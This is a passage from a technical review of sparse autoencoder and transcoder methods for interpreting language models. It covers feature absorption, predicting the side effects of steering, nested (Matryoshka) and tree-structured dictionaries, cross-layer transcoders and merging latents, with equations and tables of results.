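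This is the most direct evidence that steering with a composite latent changes several things at once that its parts can change separately, but it is very limited. The researchers call it an informal case study, used only three cities and didn't check how the edits affected the model's general behavior. Even the preferred answers had probabilities below 1 in 10,000, so the test measures which answer the model ranks higher, not what it would write. The researchers also didn't test whether latents for France or French fail to activate on "Paris", so the result is evidence about composition rather than absorption.

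### Predicting side effects before steering

Decomposing a latent shows what is in its vector but not how the model will respond to steering with it. In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (June 2026), Duan tries to predict the response from statistics that take little compute. Duan took 300 latents from each of four models and added each latent's decoder vector with strength 1 at the last token of a range of contexts.

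The first outcome is stability, or how consistently the vector changes the model's scores for the next token. If $\Delta_i$ is the change in the scores on context $i$ and $\bar\Delta$ is the average change over $n$ contexts, stability is

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \cos\left(\Delta_i, \bar\Delta\right) .$$

A value of 1 means the vector changes the scores in the same direction everywhere. A second version uses the absolute value of each cosine, so it doesn't penalise changes in the opposite direction.

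Duan measured the other outcome, collateral spread, by running a later layer's SAE and counting how many latents in a fixed set changed by more than 0.05, averaged over the contexts. Dividing this count by the average size of $\Delta_i$ gives the collateral per unit of effect.

The predictors came from four groups:

- the geometry of the latent's encoder and decoder vectors, including how crowded the decoder vector is by similar ones;
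- how often and how strongly the latent fires;
- how often it fires together with others;
- how strongly its vector affects the output scores directly, without passing through later layers.

Duan fitted a linear model to these statistics, leaving out how strongly each latent fires, and checked its predictions on latents that it had not seen. In a second test, the model chose latents that it expected to steer cleanly and others that it expected to steer messily, and Duan compared the two groups on new contexts:

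| Model | Rank correlation with stability | Rank correlation with collateral count | Stability, clean vs messy | Collateral per effect, clean vs messy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.610 vs 0.538 | 3.49 vs 4.01 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.879 vs 0.803 | 0.68 vs 0.71* |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.174 vs 0.214* | 0.433 vs 0.450 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.220 vs 0.212* | 0.209 vs 0.281 |

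An asterisk marks a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The last two columns use the absolute version of stability. For GPT-2 Small, the latents were chosen by geometry alone.

The correlations are moderate, but stronger than those from firing frequency alone. The chosen latents did better on both outcomes only in GPT-2 Small. In Gemma-2-2B, absolute stability was almost impossible to predict, with a correlation of 0.03. In Llama, a dictionary four times as wide preserved most of the predictive accuracy, but the benefit of choosing latents became less reliable and shifted from collateral to stability.

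The best single predictor of collateral also differed between models. In GPT-2 Small it was crowding, which had a correlation of 0.47 with the collateral count, and in Llama and Pythia it was the direct effect on the output. Together, the GPT-2 Small result and Khan and colleagues' finding that crowded latents need less force suggest that the same overlap can make a latent easier to steer with and its effects harder to limit to the intended change. But the two results come from different models, and crowding alone predicted collateral poorly in Gemma-2-2B.

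None of this evidence isolates the effects of absorption or composition. The collateral count includes every later latent that changes, whether the cause is an extra direction in the vector, a consequence in later layers or the intended effect. Splitting in the later dictionary can also inflate the count, because a feature split across six latents may be counted six times.

A strength of 1 is also small for steering. At the same layer of Gemma-2-2B, Chalnev and colleagues used vectors of length 1 and tried strengths above 160. Duan tested other strengths only in GPT-2 Small, where the advantage in collateral effects was already weaker at a strength of 2.

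### Building a vector from its measured effects

Chalnev and colleagues construct a new steering vector from measured effects instead of choosing among existing latents. Their method, SAE-targeted steering (SAE-TS), starts with 50,000 decoder vectors from a Gemma Scope SAE with about 65,000 latents. They steer Gemma-2-2B with each vector and record how the average activations of a smaller SAE's latents change in the generated text. They scale every vector so that it raises the model's prediction loss by 0.5, because some directions need stronger steering than others.

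They then fit a linear map that predicts the changes $\hat y$ from the steering vector $x$:

$$\hat y = xM + b .$$

Column $M_j$ of the matrix is the direction that raises the predicted activity of latent $j$ fastest. The term $b$ contains the changes predicted for every steering vector alike. To target latent $j$, they use

$$s = \frac{M_j}{\|M_j\|} - \lambda\,\frac{Mb}{\|Mb\|} ,$$

with $\lambda = 1$, and rescale the result to length 1. The first term promotes the target. The second subtracts a direction associated with the changes that tend to accompany any steering.

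They tested the method on nine topics, such as weddings and London, with text that began "I think". GPT-4o-mini rated how well each text fitted the topic and how coherent it was. The researchers scaled both ratings to run from 0 to 1, multiplied them and kept the best result across steering strengths:

| Topic | Contrastive activation addition | Single latent | SAE-TS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christian | 0.349 | 0.090 | 0.330 |
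| Conspiracy | 0.375 | 0.232 | 0.373 |
| London | 0.048 | 0.006 | 0.538 |
| Wedding | 0.177 | 0.263 | 0.543 |
| Average of all nine | 0.217 | 0.129 | 0.360 |

SAE-TS scored best on seven topics. London affects the averages a lot because both other methods failed there almost completely, but without it the averages would still be 0.24, 0.14 and 0.34. On the larger Gemma-2-9B, SAE-TS again did better on average, though contrastive activation addition sometimes beat it.

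The gain over a single latent can't be attributed to the removal of absorbed content, because SAE-TS may also help by accounting for downstream effects, as with the month latent, or by finding a direction that influences the output more than a latent that only detects the topic. The scores measure side effects only through coherence, so they would miss a fluent change of subject. For example, at very high strengths, the London vector made the model write only about fashion shows and art exhibitions in the city.

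The method also depends on the SAE used to measure the effects. Chalnev and colleagues acknowledge that it can target only features that have their own latent, which is a problem when a feature has split. Absorption should cause an error that is harder to notice. If the target is a "starts with S" latent that never fires on "short", text full of that word would be counted as a steering failure, and the fitted vector might push the model towards other S words instead.

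## Training or merging dictionaries to reduce splitting and absorption

Supernodes and corrected steering vectors work around the faults of a trained dictionary. Researchers can also change the dictionary itself by choosing another size or sparsity, training it with a different loss, or merging its latents afterwards. Most of the evidence for these remedies comes from absorption scores on the first-letter task, which don't measure whether circuits or steering improve.

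### Size and sparsity

The simplest remedy is to train a smaller dictionary. It has fewer latents for special cases, so it splits features less, and Karvonen and colleagues also found less absorption in narrower SAEs. But a smaller dictionary captures less of what the model computes. Leask and colleagues also doubt that a dictionary of any size gives a complete list of basic units.

Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs with 300,000 to 10 million latents for their 18-layer model, and with up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Reconstruction improved with size, but they also trained the larger CLTs for more steps, so size alone may not explain the improvement. The largest CLT for the 18-layer model had a normalised error of about 11.5%, with 88 latents active per token, and the largest for Haiku had an error of 21.7%, with 235 active.

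The larger CLTs were no better at matching how the model responds to changes. The researchers changed the activations at one token in the model, made the same change in the local replacement model, and compared the effects at each later layer. One layer later, the two sets of effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4, and the match worsened in the layers after that. As the CLTs grew, they matched the size of the effects less well, while the match in direction stayed about the same, with signs of a mild decline in the largest.

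Absorption could contribute to this. In the toy transcoder from the section on attribution graphs, the absorbing latent kept writing the parent feature after researchers removed the parent's source. A perturbation can also create an input with the child present but not the parent. If larger CLTs contain more absorbing latents, they should make more of these errors. Ameisen and colleagues didn't test this, and the decline in direction is too small to be a strong reason to prefer a small CLT.

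Letting more latents fire on each token also tends to reduce absorption, but the number can be too high. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) describes BatchTopK SAEs trained on toy data with known features. Their decoder vectors mixed several features both when L0 was below the true number of active features and when it was above it. Mixing makes latents resemble one another, so the researchers measured the average overlap between the decoder vectors of all $h$ latents:

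$$c_{dec} = \frac{1}{\binom{h}{2}} \sum_{i<j} \left|\cos(d_i, d_j)\right| .$$

$c_{dec}$ was lowest at the true L0. Someone training an SAE could therefore compare $c_{dec}$ at several L0 settings without labels, although a language model has no known true L0 to check the result against.

### Merging a chain across layers

A CLT also removes duplicates that arise when later layers repeat information from earlier ones. In many language models, the residual stream vector grows longer from layer to layer. Normalisation divides by that length, so information from an early layer fades unless later layers write it again. Ameisen and colleagues observed this growth in their 18-layer model. A set of single-layer transcoders needs a new latent at every layer that repeats the information, and *CLT-Forge* gives such duplicates as one reason attribution graphs become so large. A single CLT latent can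 write the information at all of those layers, which is how the CLT reduced the seven-step chain of Copenhagen latents to latents in layer 1.

This repetition differs from splitting within a layer. Sibling latents divide one feature at a single step, and a different dictionary might not divide it. The Copenhagen latents fire on the same input, and each activates the next, which may reflect separate steps in the model's computation. Merging across layers doesn't prevent splitting within a layer, since both the "during" latents and the three "Digital" latents came from CLTs.

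Ameisen and colleagues tested this remedy on circuits. These are their figures for dictionaries with 10 million latents:

| | CLT | Single-layer transcoders |
|---|---|---|
| Average path length from input to output | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| Replacement score | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Completeness score | 0.80 | 0.78 |

The replacement score is the share of influence that travels from the prompt to the output without passing through error nodes. The completeness score gives partial credit by measuring how much of the important nodes' input comes from something other than error nodes. The published scores appear beside links to example graphs, and it isn't clear whether the scores are averages over the 260 evaluation prompts or describe only those examples.

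Shorter paths are easier to follow and less likely to break. In a chain of seven latents, one missing latent stops a researcher from tracing the cause any further back.

The drawback is that the graph may leave out steps the model takes. Suppose layer 1 writes "Copenhagen", and layers 2, 3 and 4 each read it and write it again. A CLT can represent this with one latent in layer 1 that writes all four contributions. If researchers erase the signal after layer 2, the model's layers 3 and 4 have nothing to repeat, but the CLT latent has already fired and still adds their contributions.

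On the actual prompt, the CLT graph doesn't show the mutual reinforcement between Copenhagen and Denmark latents that appeared in the single-layer graph. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the model does use this reinforcement, the CLT graph is wrong about the mechanism. The single-layer graph doesn't prove that the model uses it, because that graph also comes from a replacement model. In the perturbation tests, the two kinds of transcoder matched the direction of the model's responses about equally well. The single-layer transcoders had a lower error one layer after the perturbation, but in the largest ones, errors grew slightly faster over later layers.

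CLTs also have many more parameters, because each latent has, on average, about half as many decoders as the model has layers. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT with 2 million latents for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 would take about 210 hours on one H100, a data-centre GPU. *CLT-Forge*'s developers used it to train a CLT with 65,536 latents in each of the 16 layers of Llama 3.2 1B, which took 17 hours on eight H100s. Ameisen and colleagues found that, with the same training compute, CLTs matched or outperformed single-layer transcoders, depending on the measure.

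### Nested dictionaries

Matryoshka SAEs, which Bussmann and colleagues named after Russian nesting dolls, have a loss that makes absorption more expensive. They put the latents in a fixed order and divide them into groups. The first group is a small dictionary, the first two groups together are a larger one, and so on. On Gemma-2-2B, the five nested dictionaries had 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents. For each activation, the training procedure

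1. runs the encoder once and selects the active latents;
2. reconstructs the activation from the active latents in the first group alone;
3. adds the next group and reconstructs the activation again, until every group is included;
4. adds up the errors of the five reconstructions.

If $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of dictionary sizes and the subscript $m$ means "the first $m$ latents only", the loss is

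$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \left\| a - \left(W_{dec,m}\, f_m + b_{dec}\right) \right\|_2^2 ,$$

plus a standard term that discourages latents from never firing.

The four-feature experiment shows why this helps. Suppose that there are two nested dictionaries. The small one contains only the parent's latent, and the full one also contains the child's. The parent $p$ is present alone in 20% of inputs and together with the child $c$ in 5%. The expected losses are:

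| Solution | Error of the small dictionary | Error of the full dictionary | Sparsity penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| One clean latent per feature | 0.05 | 0 | $0.30\lambda$ |
| Full absorption | 0.10 | 0 | $0.25\lambda$ |

When both features are present and the latents are clean, the small dictionary misses only $c$, so its squared error is 1. With absorption, the parent's latent does not fire on these inputs, so the small dictionary misses $p + c$ and its squared error is 2. Absorption therefore lowers the Matryoshka SAE's loss only if $\lambda$ is greater than 1. An ordinary SAE has no small dictionary inside it, so absorption lowers its loss for any positive $\lambda$.

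The protection depends on the parent and child being in different groups. If they are in the same group, every nested dictionary contains both latents or neither, and the training objective rewards absorption as much as before. Bussmann and colleagues also tried choosing random group boundaries for each batch, so that a boundary sometimes falls between any two latents. Fixed boundaries did slightly better on Gemma-2-2B.

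The small first group should also discourage splitting. It has few latents, and one latent for all punctuation marks reduces the group's error on more inputs than a latent for commas alone does.

In a toy experiment with a tree of features, the parents' latents stayed active when their children were present. In a comparison on a small model trained on children's stories, an SAE with 300 latents had one that fired on words for girls and women, including the names "Lily" and "Sue". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents also had separate latents for Lily and Sue, but its general latent for female words had no such exceptions.

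On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, Bussmann and colleagues compared SAEs with 65,536 latents, of which an average of 40 were active per token:

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

This design greatly reduced absorption but made reconstruction slightly worse. At higher L0, the model's prediction loss when run on the reconstructed activations was about the same for both designs. Training took about 50% longer.

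Bussmann and colleagues also ran two ablation tests. In the first, they trained a classifier to recognise professions from biased data in which, for example, every nurse is a woman. They then ablated the latents that represent gender and checked whether the classifier became more accurate at recognising professions. In the second, they ablated the latents for one class, which should make that class's classifier less accurate without affecting the others. Matryoshka SAEs scored considerably better than the other designs on both tests.

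These tests are closer to practical use than an absorption score. Ablating a gender latent has no effect on texts where it fails to fire, so such failures would lower both results. But the researchers measured classifiers and didn't trace circuits or steer generated text. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cautions that Matryoshka training doesn't fully resolve the faults of SAEs, and looks for ways to reduce the remaining redundancy.

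### Hedging in the small dictionaries

A small dictionary inside a larger one is still narrow, so training can lead it to hedge, as described in the previous section. There, a single latent for the parent had the lowest error when its vector leaned 13 degrees towards the child. The Matryoshka loss includes the same error. It also includes the error of the full dictionary, where the child has its own latent and a leaning parent latent only does harm. If $\theta$ is the angle of the lean, the two errors add up to

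$$\underbrace{0.20\sin^2\theta + 0.05\,(1-\sin 2\theta)}_{\text{small dictionary}} + \underbrace{0.20\sin^2\theta}_{\text{full dictionary}} ,$$

which is smallest when $\tan 2\theta = 0.25$, or at about 7 degrees. The second reconstruction halves the lean but doesn't remove it. With five nested dictionaries, if the parent is in the first group and the child in the last, four of the reconstructions lack the child and the lean grows to 11 degrees.

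To compensate, the child's latent vector contains $-0.12$ of the parent's direction at 7 degrees, so steering towards the child would slightly suppress the parent. An absorbing latent in the same example contains $+0.71$ of that direction, so steering with the Matryoshka SAE would still have much smaller side effects.

Giving the small dictionary's error a weight $w$ in the loss makes the trade-off explicit. Absorption then pays only if $\lambda$ is greater than $w$, so a large weight protects against it. But the lean satisfies

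$$\tan 2\theta = \frac{0.5\,w}{1+w} ,$$

which also grows with $w$. No weight removes both problems in this example, and the best choice depends on how often the parent and child occur.

### Penalising similar decoder vectors

Another approach adds a penalty for latents that write similar vectors. Levinson describes one such design, OrtSAE, which compares decoder vectors within chunks of the dictionary and penalises high cosine similarity. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) uses a similar penalty with the aim of making interventions affect one feature at a time. Its loss is

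$$\frac{\|\hat{a} - a\|_2}{\|a\|_2} + \lambda \left\| \mathrm{tril}(D^\top D) \right\|_F^2 ,$$

where the columns of $D$ are the decoder vectors. The matrix $D^\top D$ contains the dot product of every pair, "tril" keeps one copy of each, and the norm adds up their squares.

In the toy example, the vectors for an absorbed parent and its absorbing latent have a cosine of 0.71, which adds 0.5 to the penalty before multiplying by the coefficient. A clean parent and child add nothing, and two siblings that write the same vector add 1, so the penalty discourages both absorption and splitting.

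A penalty on the squared cosine similarity between latents may have little effect on real absorbing latents, because squaring shrinks small overlaps. The latent for "short" has a cosine of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe. If its overlap with the parent's latent is about the same, it adds 0.014 to the penalty. A penalty strong enough to remove this overlap would also push apart latents whose features the model represents with similar vectors. Levinson's own penalty is more selective, because it targets only easily decomposed vectors.

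*C²R* (2026) regularises an SAE for consistency across samples and compares it with other SAEs. The C²R dictionaries had much lower decoder similarity than BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs, and slightly lower similarity than OrtSAE. They also had the lowest absorption. The results held on both Gemma-2-2B and an 8-billion-parameter model, and changed little with the amount or source of the training text.

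Comparing decoder similarity is less informative than comparing absorption. Decoder similarity is measured as each latent's cosine similarity with its nearest neighbour, which is close to what OrtSAE's penalty directly reduces. A low value shows that the penalty worked, but not that the latents match the model's features. Neither score measures the effect on circuits or steered text.

### Building the hierarchy into the dictionary

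*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) divides an SAE into top-level latents and more specific ones below them. Its loss includes a penalty on the error when the top-level latents reconstruct the input alone, much as in a Matryoshka SAE. A second penalty makes each top-level latent's encoder row orthogonal to the decoder vectors of the other top-level latents. If the SAE's output went through the encoder again, each top-level latent's activation would then not depend on whether the others had fired.

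The second penalty wouldn't prevent absorption. In Chanin and colleagues' proof, the parent latent's encoder is $p - \delta c$ and the absorbing latent's decoder is $c + \delta p$. Their dot product is $\delta - \delta = 0$ for any amount of absorption. The absorbing latent's encoder, $c$, and the parent's decoder, $p$, are also orthogonal, so an absorbing dictionary satisfies the condition perfectly. Any protection has to come from the top level's own reconstruction error.

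*Tree SAE* goes further by assigning each latent below the top level to a parent, and allowing it to fire only when that parent fires:

$$f_i^* = \begin{cases} f_i & \text{if } f_{parent(i)}^* > 0, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The loss adds up the reconstruction errors of the first level, the first two levels and so on. During training, the method regularly moves latents that have stopped firing to parents that fire often or reconstruct poorly.

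This rule prevents a latent from fully absorbing its assigned parent. Partial absorption is still possible because the parent needs only a small positive activation for the child to fire. Each latent also has only one parent, though a word has many general properties. If the tree places "short" under a latent for adjectives, the gate doesn't stop the "short" latent from absorbing "starts with S".

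On GPT-2 Small, with dictionaries of about 24,000 latents, Tree and Matryoshka SAEs both had much less splitting and absorption than a TopK SAE. Tree SAEs were slightly worse than Matryoshka SAEs on composition but reconstructed activations better. Tree SAEs' main weakness was that many of their latents never fired. The Matching Pursuit SAE, a third design meant for hierarchies, reconstructed activations best but was worse than the TopK SAE on both splitting and absorption.

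*Tree SAE* also shows why two latents firing together is poor evidence of a hierarchy. In one dictionary, latent 1343 fired on words about time, such as "today" and "morning". Latent 15275 fired only when latent 1343 did, so the usual test would count it as a child of latent 1343. But latent 15275 responded to "Republican" and "Democrat", words on which latent 1343 was only weakly active. The researchers therefore also use a linear probe to check that both latents' decoder vectors point towards the child's concept. Tree SAEs produced more pairs that passed this stricter test than the other designs did, though some of the assigned pairs still failed it. The main experiments don't test circuits or steering.

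### What better dictionaries should change

Ameisen and colleagues suggested in 2025 that Matryoshka dictionaries might help with latents that are too general or too specific. The Matryoshka loss is easy to adapt to a transcoder, where each nested dictionary would have to predict the MLP's output. In the toy transcoder, a parent latent free of absorption would restore the missing edge from the source of $p$. The graph would also contain two nodes on a word like "short", one for the first letter and one for the word, instead of one node with a misleading label.

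The twelve prompts that end in "during" would make a good test. Researchers could train a Matryoshka CLT and an ordinary one with the same L0, and count how many of the prompts activate the most general "say 'during'" latent in each CLT. They should then ablate that latent on every prompt to check whether it affects the output. A latent that fires on all twelve prompts but has no effect would make the graphs look better without improving the explanation.

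The benefit for steering should depend on the kind of edit. Adding the parent's vector on every token might gain little, because the absorbed latent's decoder was already correct in the toy experiment. Edits that act only where a latent fires should gain more, since the latent would miss fewer tokens where its feature is present. Steering with a child's latent should add less of the parent's direction. A fair comparison would include all three kinds of edit and use steering vectors of the same length for each dictionary. It would also need to report fluency, because a small loss in reconstruction could matter if the edit replaces the model's activations with the SAE's output.

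### Merging latents after training

Retraining is expensive, so it would be useful to repair an existing dictionary by merging latents. Two latents together contribute

$$f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2$$

to the reconstruction. A single latent can reproduce this exactly on every input in only two cases. Either the decoder vectors are parallel, so that the merged latent can add up the activations, or the activations are always in the same proportion, so that it can add up the vectors. Decoder similarity detects the first case and co-activation the second.

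The two criteria can disagree completely. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that two latents in an SAE with perfect reconstruction can have a decoder cosine of 1 and a co-activation of 0, or the reverse. The table gives these two extremes, followed by the parent and child from the four-feature experiment:

| Pair of latents | Decoder cosine | Co-activation | Causal similarity | Lost by merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
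| Siblings with the same vector, on separate inputs | 1 | 0 | 0 | nothing |
| Latents that always fire together, with vectors at right angles | 0 | 1 | depends on later layers | nothing |
| Absorbed parent and absorbing latent | 0.71 | 0 | 0 | 13% |
| Clean parent and child | 0 | 0.45 | at most 0.45 | 13% |

The last column is the share of the pair's squared contribution that the best single latent doesn't reproduce. Causal similarity is the first-order version, which can't exceed co-activation if later layers respond the same way on every input. A merging rule based on causal similarity would therefore never merge ideal siblings, the clearest case for merging. A rule based on decoder vectors would merge them, but with a threshold below 0.71 it would also merge an absorbed parent with its absorbing latent.

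That second merger would be a mistake. The best single latent for the pair is the hedged latent from the narrow dictionary, so merging would replace absorption with hedging.

Merging siblings also loses information if their vectors differ. In the earlier steering example, five siblings had a shared part that made up 40% of each vector's squared length. Replacing all five vectors with their average would discard 48% of each one's squared length. Some of that might be context that the model uses, so merging would assume an answer to the question that the swap experiment with the "during" latents was meant to test.

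A latent that merges siblings has several encoders, because one encoder row with one threshold may not be able to fire on all the siblings' inputs and nothing else. The merged latent therefore works like a supernode with fixed members. *CLT-Forge* has an interface for defining such clusters and intervening on them, but users have to choose the members.

Absorption calls for dividing a latent instead. If $p$ is the parent's direction with length 1, a researcher can move the absorbing latent's contribution along $p$ to the parent's latent:

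$$f_{parent}' = f_{parent} + f_{abs}\,(d_{abs}\cdot p), \qquad d_{abs}' = d_{abs} - (d_{abs}\cdot p)\,p .$$

If the parent's latent writes $p$, this leaves the reconstruction unchanged on every input. In the toy example, the parent's latent gets an activation of 1 where the child is present, and the absorbing latent keeps only the child's direction. Ablating or resetting the parent's latent would then also work on "short". But the added activation still comes from the absorbing latent's encoder, which reads $c$, so in an attribution graph the source of $p$ would still have no edge to the parent feature on that word. Only retraining the encoder could restore that edge.
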